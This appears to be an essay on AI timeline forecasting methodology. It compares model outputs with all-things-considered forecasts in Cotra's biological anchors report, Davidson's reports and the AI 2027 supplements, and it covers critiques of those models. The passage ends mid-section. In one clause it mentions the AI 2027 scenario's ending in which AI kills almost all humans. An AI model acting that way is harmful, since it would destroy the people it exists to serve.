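# Reporting model output separately from all-things-considered forecasts

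## What the two numbers mean, and how Open Philanthropy's reports used them

Some forecasters of advanced AI publish both the date their quantitative model gives for an event and the date they expect after allowing for what the model omits or may get wrong. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave both dates for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can fully automate an AI company's coding work. They appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents the forecasting group's simulation for predicting the pace of AI progress. With Lifland's settings, the model's median was late 2030, while Lifland's own median was mid-2032. The gap was mainly due to undiscovered limitations and mistakes in the model, and a possible shortage of training data, which the model does not represent.

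The late-2030 date comes from a *model output* (also called a within-model forecast), the probability distribution that a quantitative model produces from its parameters. A *parameter* is a quantity that the forecaster estimates, from data or by judgement, and feeds into the model. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The mid-2032 date comes from Lifland's *all-things-considered forecast*, a final view of what will happen that weighs the model output with everything else the forecaster knows. The *adjustment* is the difference between the two, here about a year and a half at the median.

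Both forecasts are distributions, and a single date only summarises one. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The *mode* is the most likely date. An *80% interval* runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) also gives its uncertainty in this form. Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. When the late tail is that long, the mode usually falls well before the median, so a median of 2032 does not mean that 2032 is the most likely year. The adjustment can also differ between percentiles. Lifland moved the 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085.

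### What a simulation leaves out

A forecaster who is unsure of a parameter can give the model a range instead of a single number. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. The model output is the distribution of the resulting dates.

In an invented model, the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, and the milestone arrives after a certain number of doublings. The forecaster thinks each doubling takes four to eight months and that eight to fourteen doublings remain. A run of the model that draws four months and eight doublings reaches the milestone in 32 months, while one that draws eight months and fourteen doublings takes more than nine years. The model's probability that the milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs that reach it by then.

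Every one of these runs assumes steady doubling. More runs or wider parameter ranges will not capture a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips, or a speed-up caused by AI taking over part of the research. The spread of results measures uncertainty about the parameters, given the model's structure. A modeller can build in other structures, but only those the modeller thinks of. The AI Futures Project, for example, allowed for slower growth in computing power and for doublings that get easier as tasks get longer.

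Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this limit is a general one. An argument can allow for an error in one of its parts, for instance by offering two routes to the same point. It cannot fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that takes a further argument at a higher level. What an expert's calculation provides is therefore the probability of an event *given that the calculation is sound*. To get the probability of the event itself, one has to add the other case:

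P(X) = c · P(X if the model is sound) + (1 − c) · P(X if it is not)

Here X is the event and c is the credence that the model is sound. The paper concerns catastrophes with tiny probabilities, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Suppose a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, the chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

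Ord and colleagues add that the correction hardly matters when the starting probability is moderate. It might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. The correction is that small only because the chance of a flaw is so small. Forecasters of AI trust their models much less than that, so the formula can still matter for AI timelines, where the probabilities in dispute are often between 10% and 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, called the 2025 model the best of its kind but wrote in the same passage that he did not trust it that much, even on timelines.

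Ord and colleagues also show how to think about c by dividing soundness into three parts, which are whether the background theory is adequate, whether the particular model derived from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so a timelines model might count as adequate if its dates are right to within a few years. The credences multiply, so a forecaster who gives 90% to each part should give 73% to the whole. The calculations can't be taken for granted either, since audits of spreadsheets in real use have found errors in about 88% of them.

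In an invented example, a timeline model's median is the end of 2030. The forecaster is 70% confident that the model is sound and thinks progress is probably slower if it isn't.

| By the end of | Model output | If the model is unsound | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| 2032 | 60% | 27% | 50% |
| 2045 | 90% | 50% | 78% |

The 2032 row, for instance, is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 27%, or about 50%. The median has moved two years later, and the 90th percentile has moved much further, from 2045 to a date beyond the end of the table. These shifts don't follow from doubt about the model alone. The direction of the adjustment depends on what the forecaster expects to happen if the model fails, which the formula does not specify. If the forecaster had put 70% in the first row of the third column, believing that the model misses some source of acceleration, the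 chance by 2030 would have risen to 56%. Lifland does not report having done a calculation like this. The AI Futures Project says its adjustments rest on intuition and other factors, and some of them correct for known omissions, such as data, where the forecaster has a view about the direction of the error.

People who write about forecasting also call an estimate "all-things-considered" when someone has shifted it from their own impression towards the opinions of others. For example, an economist who thinks a recession unlikely might raise her estimate after hearing that ten respected colleagues expect one, without using a model. Lifland's year-and-a-half shift, by contrast, reflects his own opinion of his own model. A final forecast can contain both kinds of shift, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell them apart. The AI Futures Project said it deferred little to experts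 because they disagree and few seem to have thought hard about the question. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition.

### The biological anchors report

The practice has precedents at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, sets a standard for such work. Writers should open with their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most to them, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has, so that readers can judge how far to change their own minds. Readers who accept a calculation but distrust the writer's hunch can't do this if a single figure blends the two. Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines followed the standard to varying degrees.

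The best known report is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution. As a proxy, Cotra asked when someone could afford the computation to train a single model capable of that impact.

The estimate starts from the human brain, which on the report's central figure performs about 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second. Evolution's designs tend to be more efficient than human ones, so Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many. A model of that size, built like current neural networks, would have some 3 × 10^14 adjustable values to learn. Training it would then take

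operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points,

where the number of data points grows with the size of the model. The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the time a model must act before it learns whether it has done well. For a model that predicts the next word this is about a second. For a skill whose success shows only after years, it could be years. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty, and split it into short, medium and long versions whose median requirements ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

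Those are three of the six "anchors". Of the other three, the lifetime anchor counts only the computation one brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations over thirty years. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by every ancestor with neurons, over roughly a billion years. The genome anchor is based on a model with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes. Cotra then projected how fast better algorithms would lower each requirement, how fast hardware would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the largest budget can buy the required computation by then.

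The anchors lie so far apart that the answer depends heavily on how much weight each one gets, and no data settle the weights. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra called choosing them the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". She gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors because they look unlike anything that works in machine learning, and to any route that would already be cheap, reasoning that if a million dollars could buy transformative AI, someone would have bought it. People who expected AI within about five years objected that this came close to ruling out their view in advance. In setting the weights, she also gave some credence to the judgement of people who favoured the cheap routes, though their arguments had not persuaded her. As a check, she tried weighting all six anchors equally. The median barely moved, but the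 chances within five and ten years changed considerably.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the six anchors share 90% of the weight, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of them greatly underestimate the computation needed. Cotra let that 10% share shrink to 3% by 2100. It accounts for some model uncertainty within the model itself, but it can only move the predicted arrival of transformative AI later.

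Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting model output as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra stated a median of 2050, which looks like rounding. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the model's figures had been close to her all-things-considered probabilities, because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to move away from them. She added that those probabilities had fluctuated, and that she might have given meaningfully different numbers on another day. The two-year difference between the medians is well within that variation.

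Cotra wrote that the report's conclusions were her own and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When she announced the report on a public forum, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the key graphs on their own. These warnings distinguish her views from her employer's, but not from the model's output. Some readers ignored her disclaimer about Open Philanthropy. For example, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a later forum post, treats the 2050 median as the centre of the organisation's position.

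Filan asked how the uncertainty inside the model compared with the chance that the model was wrong. Cotra answered that the chance of model error was considerable but smaller, since the model's own estimate of the training computation already spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Later in the interview, she said her distribution was "somewhat wider than what is spat out by the model". The separation between model output and forecast was therefore partial in 2020, when readers got one distribution and a list of caveats, and became explicit in the interview and the 2022 update. Even then, readers were told that the adjustment widened the distribution, but not by how much.

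One commenter on the 2020 announcement proposed something close to the later practice. The commenter argued that people should stop averaging Cotra's result with those of other models and instead start from her framework, extend it to cover whatever they thought important, and then adjust the answer for everything still unmodelled.

The gap between a model's output and an all-things-considered forecast can be large. In Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were run through Cotra's model and implied about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75%. Either they saw strong reasons for delay that the model lacks, or their separate answers were inconsistent, and the two figures alone are not enough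 to tell which.

### Karnofsky's synthesis and Davidson's reports

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, published a different kind of forecast on his blog, Cold Takes. In four posts condensing hundreds of pages of technical reports, he estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He drew on Cotra's report, a survey of AI researchers, Tom Davidson's work on priors and studies of long-run economic growth, but gave no formula for combining them.

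Here the separation is explicit, though the model outputs are other people's. Karnofsky's numbers are more cautious than Cotra's, with a median about eight years later and a lower figure for 2100, even though Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes hers as the forecast he found most informative. He thought the number of assumptions behind it made it less reliable. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method is valuable for setting rough limits on the date, and says that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He also called the method his biggest "non-trust-based" input, which implies that he relied on other people's judgement too. His forecast therefore reflects both doubt about models and deference to people, and he did not say how much of each.

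Using several reports can average out their errors, and it can also reduce the chance that everything one relies on is flawed. Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument reduces this chance if it is independent of the first. Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors is fairly independent of the other reports because it does not rely on the brain or on biological anchors. Davidson estimated the probability that a person should assign to human-level AI after being cut off from the world since the field began in 1956, knowing only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036. This estimate is explicitly, and by design, separate from an all-things-considered forecast, because the calculation deliberately ignores what present AI systems can do. Davidson offered it as a starting point for readers to update.

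Davidson's 2023 takeoff report is less independent because it takes its estimate of the training requirement from the biological anchors method. It adds the effect of AI automating part of the research that improves AI. With the parameters Davidson chose, the model gave 2040 for human-level AI. The report only partly separates model output from an all-things-considered forecast. Its title, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, attributes the results to a framework, but the report offers readers who want a date little besides the model output.

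Epoch AI, a research group outside Open Philanthropy, drew a similar distinction for a related model in the same year. The model's default inputs gave a median of 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that those inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the staff's all-things-considered view, but it does not give a figure for that view.

Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040 by 2022. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s was no longer plausible, mainly because Cotra's report had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had told Filan that, apart from the anchors themselves, this was the parameter she knew least about. She had also said that the median was the part of the result she was most confident in. She had widened her distribution on both sides, which did not correct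 the error in its centre. Davidson's model was wrong in a similar way, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when newer data is entered.

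## The AI 2027 supplements of April 2025

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost all humans in 2030. Supplements set out the reasoning behind its dates. In one of them, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted the arrival of a *superhuman coder* (SC), an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many of these AIs as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own numbers.

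The scenario's dates did not come from the models. In *50* (2026), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came fairly late, and that moving the scenario by a year would have taken a lot of work. He described the forecasts as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and 2027 was among the most likely years in every model, though most of the medians were later.

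### Two models and a final row

The time-horizon model extends a trend that METR found. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The model starts from the 15-minute time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% reliability and doubles it about every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching that takes about 16 doublings, or six years at a steady pace. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which Lifland thought 45% likely, it takes about three years. The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about a month because companies have better models than they release, and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research.

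The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It forecasts when AI will saturate the benchmark, meaning it scores about as well as the best human would with eight hours for each task. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder, such as handling larger codebases and working without ready-made feedback. The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the simulation shortens the total as AI speeds up research. A bug in the code made this speedup too strong. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and said it had changed the model's median by about nine months.

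The supplement's summary gives these medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

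All the final medians are later than the model medians. The size of Lifland's adjustment depends on which model is the baseline. He put significantly more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model, whose unrounded median was December 2028, so his adjustment was between one and two years. Jurkovic's final interval is wider than the time-horizon model's but ends four years before the benchmarks-and-gaps model's, so the final row isn't simply the later model with more uncertainty.

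The supplement says that the final forecast in that row takes into account the models and other possible influences, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. It gives no weights for the models, no probabilities for the other influences and no calculation. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal called the row a subjective adjustment. Lifland did not give his own reasons until January 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, where he mentioned both possible flaws in the model and other approaches that pointed to later dates.

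FutureSearch explained its adjustment much sooner. In a post called *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Dan Schwarz, one of its forecasters, gave the unrounded medians as January 2032 within the model and November 2033 overall. Schwarz called this a shift of about one year, although the dates are 22 months apart, and gave three main reasons:

- Governments might intervene more, or a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might interrupt progress.
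- Leading AI companies might stumble, for instance if OpenAI lost the lawsuit over its for-profit arm.
- The companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

Readers can check these reasons for delay against events, though Schwarz did not say how many months each one added. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch checked the point about priorities itself. It judged that Anthropic was using coding agents heavily to speed up its own research, while OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products, and counted this as light evidence for a slower takeoff.

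Even FutureSearch did not always distinguish its model output from its all-things-considered forecast. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares "our 2032" with the other forecasters' medians, and its author moves from 2032 to 2031 after a year in which several of the scenario's predictions had started to look accurate. But 2032 was FutureSearch's model output. Its all-things-considered median was 2033, and the April 2025 medians that the post gives for the other forecasters are also all-things-considered.

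### What the headline chart assumed

The chart at the top of the timelines supplement shows model output conditional on no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by the companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. Schwarz wrote that this headline result "assumes away certain concerns".

Lifland and Jurkovic don't say which of these conditions still apply in the all-things-considered row. FutureSearch's forecast drops at least two of them, since its reasons include government intervention and an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The mention of geopolitics suggests something similar for the other two forecasters, but they could allow for trade disputes and still assume there will be no war. Neither the supplement nor Schwarz says whether the final row allows for pandemics or solar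 flares.

Dropping one of the conditions changes the forecast even if the model is perfect. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028 if nothing interferes, and a forecaster sees a 15% chance of a war or a ban that would prevent one by then. The unconditional chance is 0.85 × 50%, or about 43%. Some of the adjustment may therefore come from dropping conditions and some from doubts about the model, but the table does not separate the two.

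The benchmarks-and-gaps model also accounts for some macroeconomic limits. It halves the growth of computing power from 2029, because investment can't keep rising at the current rate, and slows the growth of the research workforce from about 2028. A forecaster who moved the final date later because money might run short would need to leave out any slowdown the model already included.

### Judgement inside the model output

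The rows labelled as model output also contain a great deal of judgement. According to a disclaimer added to both supplements in December 2025, this is because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

The date at which AI saturates RE-Bench is one example. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past high scores, and it reached the saturation score in 2026. The simulation instead uses 80% intervals that the forecasters entered, which run from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The stated reason for departing from the curve was that the first three months of 2025 had passed without a new high score. That supports a slightly later date, but it does little to explain why Lifland's interval is four years longer than Jurkovic's. The curve's own interval can't be used to choose between them, because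 it covered only uncertainty about the highest possible score.

The required time horizon varies even more. Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks that take six months. He then raised the figure to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's test tasks leave out difficulties of real work and the people who set the human times were not the very best. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland's final figure is about 80 times as long, a gap of more than six doublings, or over two years at the starting pace. Lifland's increase means the model already includes an adjustment for what METR's tasks miss.

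Deference to other people's opinions also affected the model's output before any adjustment. Lifland told AXRP that he thought the time horizon would probably grow faster than exponentially, but he was unsure how much evidence there was and many others seemed to disagree. He therefore gave faster growth and steady exponential growth 45% each, and slower growth the remaining 10%.

The gaps in the benchmarks-and-gaps model show how much depends on such choices. These are the forecasters' medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

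| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised company work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps ("unknown unknowns") | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to roughly 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, though medians of skewed distributions don't add exactly. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same interval for saturating RE-Bench, so the three-year difference between their model medians comes mainly from the gaps. That difference is larger than FutureSearch's 22-month adjustment.

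Schwarz called feedback the biggest crux. FutureSearch reasoned that if a human needs six months for a task, researchers may also need about six months to produce training examples or check an AI's answers. Lifland expected an AI that could already do long tasks with clear feedback to learn vaguer ones fairly easily, though he admitted that progress on benchmarks had repeatedly brought less practical benefit than he expected. FutureSearch expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland used an estimate of about fiftyfold. He also widened his range for cost and speed "for good measure", another small allowance for error inside a parameter.

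The final forecast may count unknown difficulties twice, because the model already includes a gap for them, shown in the last row of the table. For FutureSearch, the gap and the final adjustment seem to cover different things. Schwarz's leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication among AI agents working as a team, whereas the reasons for the adjustment concern governments and companies. Lifland's case is less clear, because one of his later reasons was that the model might be missing factors, and a missing technical skill could be covered by either the gap or the adjustment. Any overlap is probably small compared with his total adjustment of one to two years, since his median for the gap is 5.5 months at the 2024 pace, and less in calendar time once AI speeds up research. His other reasons, such as a poor framework, would not count anything twice, because a gap measured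 in months can't correct a model with the wrong structure.

### Adjustments along the way in the takeoff supplement

The takeoff supplement starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and forecasts how soon artificial superintelligence (ASI) would follow. ASI means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need without AI's help and how much AI would speed up the work. The median date for ASI was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. The summary table has no separate all-things-considered row. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead adjusted some of the parameters as they went.

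One of these parameters is how much a superhuman coder would speed up research on AI software. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed several effects, such as temporarily putting all of a company's computing power behind its most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster) and wasting less computing power (1.2 to 2 times). Multiplying the effects gave 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, though they noted that their real uncertainty was larger. They had reason to go higher, since the coder would also help somewhat in choosing experiments, and reason to go lower, since extending the same method to the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, gave an implausible result. They settled on 5, which they called a guess.

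One method gave an implausible speed-up of 417 times. Two others, based on surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that 417 "feels too high" and chose 25, partly because the other two methods agreed so closely. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which comes from one informal survey with eight answers.

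The forecasters calculated how long humans would need to complete the last step to ASI without AI or extra computing power, and the 90th percentile was a million years. They thought this was probably too high but kept it because progress might conceivably slow dramatically if computing power stayed fixed.

Because these changes affect parameters, they also change the simulation's final dates. A reader who disagrees can put 5.8 back into the published code. But the reader cannot see what either forecaster believed after allowing for the model's omissions, which include growth in computing power and uncertainty about the speed-ups. The supplement also combines two people's views, since Kokotajlo chose some parameters and Lifland chose others. According to a footnote, the result is closer to Kokotajlo's opinion.

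### The revision of May 2025

In May 2025, Lifland revised both timelines models after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 months to the benchmarks-and-gaps median. Together, all the changes moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The 90th percentile of the time-horizon model moved from 2039 to 2052.

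Lifland added the new results to the summary table, but the all-things-considered row kept its April label and its median of 2030. Subtracting the May benchmarks-and-gaps result from that row gives almost no adjustment, because the two figures come from different months. If part of the April adjustment allowed for mistakes in the model, correcting mistakes should have shrunk that part, but not the part for geopolitics. But the AI Futures Project records that Lifland's overall median for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks did move, from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the timelines model.

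## Objections to adjusting, and what forecasting research found

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the timelines supplement. After working through the code, titotal argued that the models' structure had little justification and little support from data. The critique did not assess the all-things-considered forecast, which was the one the forecasters themselves believed, because the supplement gave no further information about it.

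titotal did object to judgement inside the models, such as the dates that Lifland and Jurkovic entered for the saturation of RE-Bench in place of their fitted curve. Lifland replied in a comment on the forum LessWrong, which also spoke for Kokotajlo, that he strongly favoured intuitive adjustments on top of quantitative modelling when estimating parameters. He would have liked more empirical support, but thought no one could yet get it for every factor that mattered.

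The fitted curve also depends on judgement. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and Lifland rejected any fit that levelled off at a score of 0.5, because the benchmark's reference solutions already score 1.0. He accepted that his own ceiling was a guess. But a guessed ceiling is easier to criticise than a guessed date, because a reader can change it and see how the curve changes. Lifland also accepted titotal's point that the RE-Bench dates were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend, and said the benchmark perhaps did not belong in the model. titotal could find that inconsistency only because the forecasters had published both the dates and the trend.

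Lifland defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that it was the least bad timelines model available and that publishing it let others see where the estimates came from, criticise them and build something better. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in it. Lifland first wrote that titotal's critique would not significantly move the team's overall median, then edited his comment to say that it plausibly would.

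Others defended the model because people need something to act on. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, objected that titotal was largely holding the forecast to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI with or without a good model, and that estimates published with their reasons help them. titotal had warned against basing life decisions on such models and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models*, a forum post, answers that doing nothing is also a bet, and that AI policy may offer no plan that works well under both short and long timelines. Its author distrusted the model's faster-than-exponential growth and had rerun the simulation with the probability of such growth set to about zero.

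All this is a case for publishing a model. It leaves open whether a forecaster should then move away from the model's answer.

### Adjustments without reasons

A reader has to know what went into a forecast to find an error in it. The April 2025 supplement gave no weights or calculation for its final row, so readers could accept or ignore the row but could not correct it. titotal ignored it but did not argue against adjusting in general.

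Publishing both numbers at least shows how large the unexplained part is. If Lifland had given only his final median of 2030, readers could not have known that considerations outside the models had shifted it by one to two years. Forecasters can also explain their adjustments, as FutureSearch did. Lifland's argument from transparency supports publishing the model, but it doesn't justify leaving an adjustment unexplained. A forecaster who publishes code so that others can trace an estimate has the same reason to explain the adjustment.

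Some knowledge may be hard to put into words. In the comments on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, habryka argued that people forecasting something this complicated rely on a mental model that must be consistent with far more than a formal model could represent. If that is right, forecasters who adjust only for reasons they can state will throw information away. But readers usually learn to trust unstated judgement by seeing past successes, and nobody has a record of predicting superhuman coders.

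### One opinion stated twice

A forecaster who sets parameters by judgement usually has some idea of the date each value leads to, and may adjust the values, deliberately or not, until the date looks right. The model output then reflects what the forecaster already believed, so its closeness to the final forecast doesn't confirm that forecast.

One commenter under Lifland's reply argued along these lines, describing the technical details as free parameters tuned to support the forecasters' intuitions. The commenter still gave those intuitions some weight because the forecasters had a good record on AI. But a plain extrapolation of METR's trend would have been a different kind of evidence, since METR's data don't depend on anyone's intuitions about the date.

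titotal's analysis of the time-horizon model shows how much a single choice can do. In the faster-than-exponential case, where doublings start at 4.5 months and each takes 10% less time than the last, the time needed for n of them, in months, is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The total time never exceeds 45 months for any number of doublings. The 16 doublings to Lifland's required time horizon take about 37 months. An AI that started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would need about 36 more doublings, but they would add only eight months. When a Reddit user made this change in the full simulation, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

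In these runs, the date depends largely on the shape of the curve, which the forecasters chose by judgement. Lifland agreed that the choice was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative curve less plausible. He said that someone who ruled out this kind of acceleration but accepted his other choices would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. His revised models gave about 25% to 40%.

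Lifland partly conceded the wider point. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said the modelling had changed his mind and Kokotajlo's. According to AXRP, Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s a year before AI 2027 came out, and around 2031 after the work on the timelines forecast. Kokotajlo said the model was a significant part of the reason he moved to 2028.

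These shifts are evidence that the model output was more than a copy of prior opinion. They aren't conclusive, because METR published its time-horizon data during the same period and both men learned from that too. Lifland's 2025 correction of the model is better evidence, because it was part of the reason his overall median moved later by two years. If the model had only reproduced his opinion, fixing it would not have changed his median.

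Lifland also told AXRP about a partial safeguard. To decide how quickly doublings get easier, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length were, without knowing what parameter values his answers implied. He then chose the value that best fitted his answers, while giving some weight to past data. This makes it harder to choose a parameter value to get a preferred date, although the answers still come from the same person.

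The two numbers are therefore not independent forecasts. Averaging Lifland's model median of 2028 with his final median of 2030 would count the model twice, because his final forecast is already partly based on the model.

### Authority borrowed from the model

Code and long appendices make a forecast look rigorous. If the forecasters reached their view mainly in some other way, readers who trust it because of the appendices do so for the wrong reason. titotal thought a compelling story combined with apparently rigorous research might explain why AI 2027 spread so widely.

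How much this applies depends on what the models contributed. habryka, who was not speaking for the team, saw the timelines supplement as a sanity check on the scenario's premise and wondered whether it would have been better to leave out the supplements. Another commenter had found that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story.

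After comparing memories with Lifland, Kokotajlo replied that habryka's account was "somewhat accurate" but understated the models' role. The team first chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median at the time, based on arguments about training AI for long tasks and on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication. The team would have rewritten the scenario if they had concluded from the finished model that 2027 was implausible.

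Reviewers had also given the model little attention. In the same discussion on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of the people behind AI 2027 estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team had sent the write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts, but almost none seemed to have looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did, but the team mainly wanted their parameter estimates and did not ask for comments on the model's design. None of the reviewers raised titotal's criticisms.

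Lifland agreed that readers could have gotten the wrong impression, since the supplement did not prominently state how much it relied on debatable parameter choices, though he pointed out that its opening chart hinted at this by showing three different forecasts. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because people unused to this style of forecasting might conclude that the model was useless, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. The forecasters added one in December 2025, eight months after AI 2027 was published. Almost a million people had visited its website in the first few weeks.

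A separate final forecast can reduce this problem. If it differs from the model's output by a year or two, readers can see that the forecaster doesn't fully trust the model. This works only if readers see both, and the supplement's opening chart left out the final forecasts.

### Two chances to be right

A forecaster with two published dates could later claim credit for whichever came closer. With his April 2025 numbers, Lifland could cite the benchmarks-and-gaps model if a superhuman coder arrived in 2028 and his final forecast if it arrived in 2030. The scenario gives a third date, March 2027.

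The labels are the main protection against this. Calling one forecast all-things-considered commits the forecaster to it in advance, and the model output then counts only towards the model's record. The commitment holds only if forecasters use the labels consistently. FutureSearch did not do so in its 2026 update.

Judging the probabilities instead of the medians also helps, because nobody can decide afterwards what counts as close. If a forecaster gave an event a 40% chance of happening by a certain date and the model gave it 50%, a scoring rule can compare the two forecasts.

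### Forecasts that companies adjust

Adjusting makes sense only if judgement improves on the model. Researchers can test this in companies that forecast demand for their products, where people adjust many forecasts and soon learn the outcomes. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies. A computer system made each forecast, and the company's planners could then change it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances.

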